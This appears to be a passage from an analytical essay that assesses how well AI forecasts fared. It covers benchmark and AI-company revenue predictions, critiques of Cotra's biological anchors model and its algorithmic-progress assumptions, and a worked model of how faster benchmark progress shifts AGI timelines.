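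| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was badly off. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

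The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. The survey's starting figure was out of date; the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, their assumption would have given at most $19.2 billion.

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the XPT's participants had. They may have been more skilled, but their task was also easier, because they were predicting one year ahead rather than two or three and had already seen ChatGPT and the first reasoning models.

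### Which parts of the biological anchors model failed

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published a retrospective on Cotra's 2020 model. He argued that most of its assumptions had held up. He wrote that AI had improved mainly through more computation, that progress had been smooth enough to measure, and that her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. He thought the model's main error was its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's data showed an improvement of about 200%, or a tripling each year.

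Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress on the study of image classifiers that matched AlexNet, then assumed an even slower rate for a transformative model. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the compute savings on AlexNet's easy task, while frontier language models still had a lot of room to improve.

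Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, but that it actually got 10.7 times better. The 3.6 looks like a mistake, because he gives the same figure for the actual growth in physical computation. *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be the analysis he used, gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original model.

A rough calculation shows how much these rates matter. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about 12 orders of magnitude, starting from the 10^23 FLOP that GPT-3 took in 2020. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, crossing that distance takes

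12 / log₁₀(g)

years. With g at 2.5, physical computation grows about 1.9-fold a year and algorithms contribute the other 1.3.

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5-fold | 2050 |
| Algorithms at the AlexNet rate, without Cotra's slowdown | 3.2-fold | 2044 |
| Actual growth in physical computation | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Actual algorithmic progress | 5.8-fold | 2036 |
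| Both actual rates | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the date by 14 years, which supports Alexander's diagnosis. Correcting physical computation alone moves it by almost as much, but that correction applies more to Davidson's model than to Cotra's. Her budget for 2025 was too high, and her projected growth in computation would have fallen behind the recent trend only after 2025.

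The table also bears on an argument in the comments, where one reader suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the reader said, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because the AlexNet study was practically the only one she could have used, and that even a more generous reading of it would have given too late a date. The 2044 row supports him. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 revision reached 2040 through several other changes, so the model must have left her plenty of room. It did, but that doesn't show that social pressure kept her from choosing an earlier date in 2020.

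Alexander oversimplifies when he writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. In *Takeoff speeds update*, newly measured trends in computation and algorithms account for only about half of the ten-year shift, moving full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest comes from a judgment that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cuts the estimated computation needed to train AGI from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The update's author concedes that the 2.5% figure is hard to ground in data, and nobody has been able to check how much computation AGI needs.

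A commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out another weakness in Cotra's training requirement, and Alexander repeated the point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. To estimate how much less efficient the AI of 2020 was than a brain, Cotra compared dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, among other things. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same result in 2000 or 2040. But her model treats the resulting requirement as the one for 2020 algorithms and reduces it for each later year of progress. If the comparisons aren't tied to a particular year, the choice of 2020 is arbitrary. With efficiency tripling each year, starting the reductions five years earlier would lower the requirement about 240-fold.

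*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* rejects the bio anchors method. Its author accepts that multiplying rough guesses can work. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But this only works if each guess has some connection to the answer, and the author sees none between the computation in nematodes and the compute needed to train AGI. Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. The author sees little reason to trust the middle anchors either, since the process that produced them also produced the nematode anchor.

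They also disagree about whether AI went through a paradigm change, a possibility Eliezer Yudkowsky raised when he criticised the report. Alexander thinks it didn't, but the other author points to reasoning models, which use extra computation while answering. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that the technique gave roughly two years of progress almost for free, but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. If that is right, the gain was a one-off and doesn't undermine Cotra's basic approach.

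Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher whom Alexander quotes, had earlier criticized Cotra for giving the training requirement a wide distribution but using single values for chip prices and algorithmic progress. Her model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to arrival dates as early as today's typical median forecast, even though she said she had spent the least time on the input that turned out to be wrong.

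Cotra has since written about her errors, though not in reply to Alexander. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she said that forecasts she had made in January about software engineering that year already felt much too conservative. She now works at METR, whose measurements she was forecasting. She was one of the better short-range forecasters, having come third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

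### Whether a missed benchmark means a late AGI date

The superforecasters underestimated both how much computation companies would buy and how high AI would score. These errors are connected, because larger training runs were a main cause of the higher scores. Compute models use the same growth in computation to date AGI, so someone who underestimates that growth will tend to predict too late a date for AGI.

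The argument is strongest for AGI questions that consist of tests. The XPT's "advanced AI" question requires an AI to pass four tests, one of which is an exam like MMLU, and the superforecasters gave the actual MMLU score a 7.2% chance. If they were that far off about this kind of exam after two or three years, their date of 2060 for passing all four tests is probably too late.

The four AI results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who started with even odds between the two views would end up 98% sure that the experts' was better. If all four outcomes had a single cause, such as language models that reason better than anyone expected, the combined ratio would be only about 3 and the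 confidence about 75%. The lower figure is more realistic, since all four are written tests that benefit from the same improvements.

The institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks, including from AI. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it appears, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and a person can expect AGI soon and still think it safe.

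The AI Digest survey more directly compares forecasters who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who gave later dates. The earlier group predicted higher scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the survey can't show how accurate people who expect them in 2060 would have been.

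A forecaster can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still give a late date for AGI. Epoch AI says that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, differ largely over how much can be learned from benchmarks about progress towards it. The problems in RE-Bench, for instance, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

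Suppose the wait for AGI consists of a years of progress that benchmarks measure and b years of progress that they don't. If measured progress turns out to be s times as fast as expected, the new wait is

a / s + b

In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060, 38 years away. Suppose progress on benchmarks were twice as fast as they expected. If benchmarks measured all the progress needed, the date would move to 2041. If benchmarks measured only 10 years' worth of it, those 10 years would shrink to five and the date would move to 2055.

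Revenue is a partial check on b, because companies pay for AI that is useful to them, whatever its test scores. Even forecasters with very early AGI dates underestimated revenue, which counts against the idea that AI's usefulness at work lags far behind its benchmark scores. The revenue is much weaker evidence of an economic transformation, since $30 billion a year is about 0.03% of world output. Someone could have forecast that figure exactly and still doubt that AI will ever make the world economy grow by 15% in a year.
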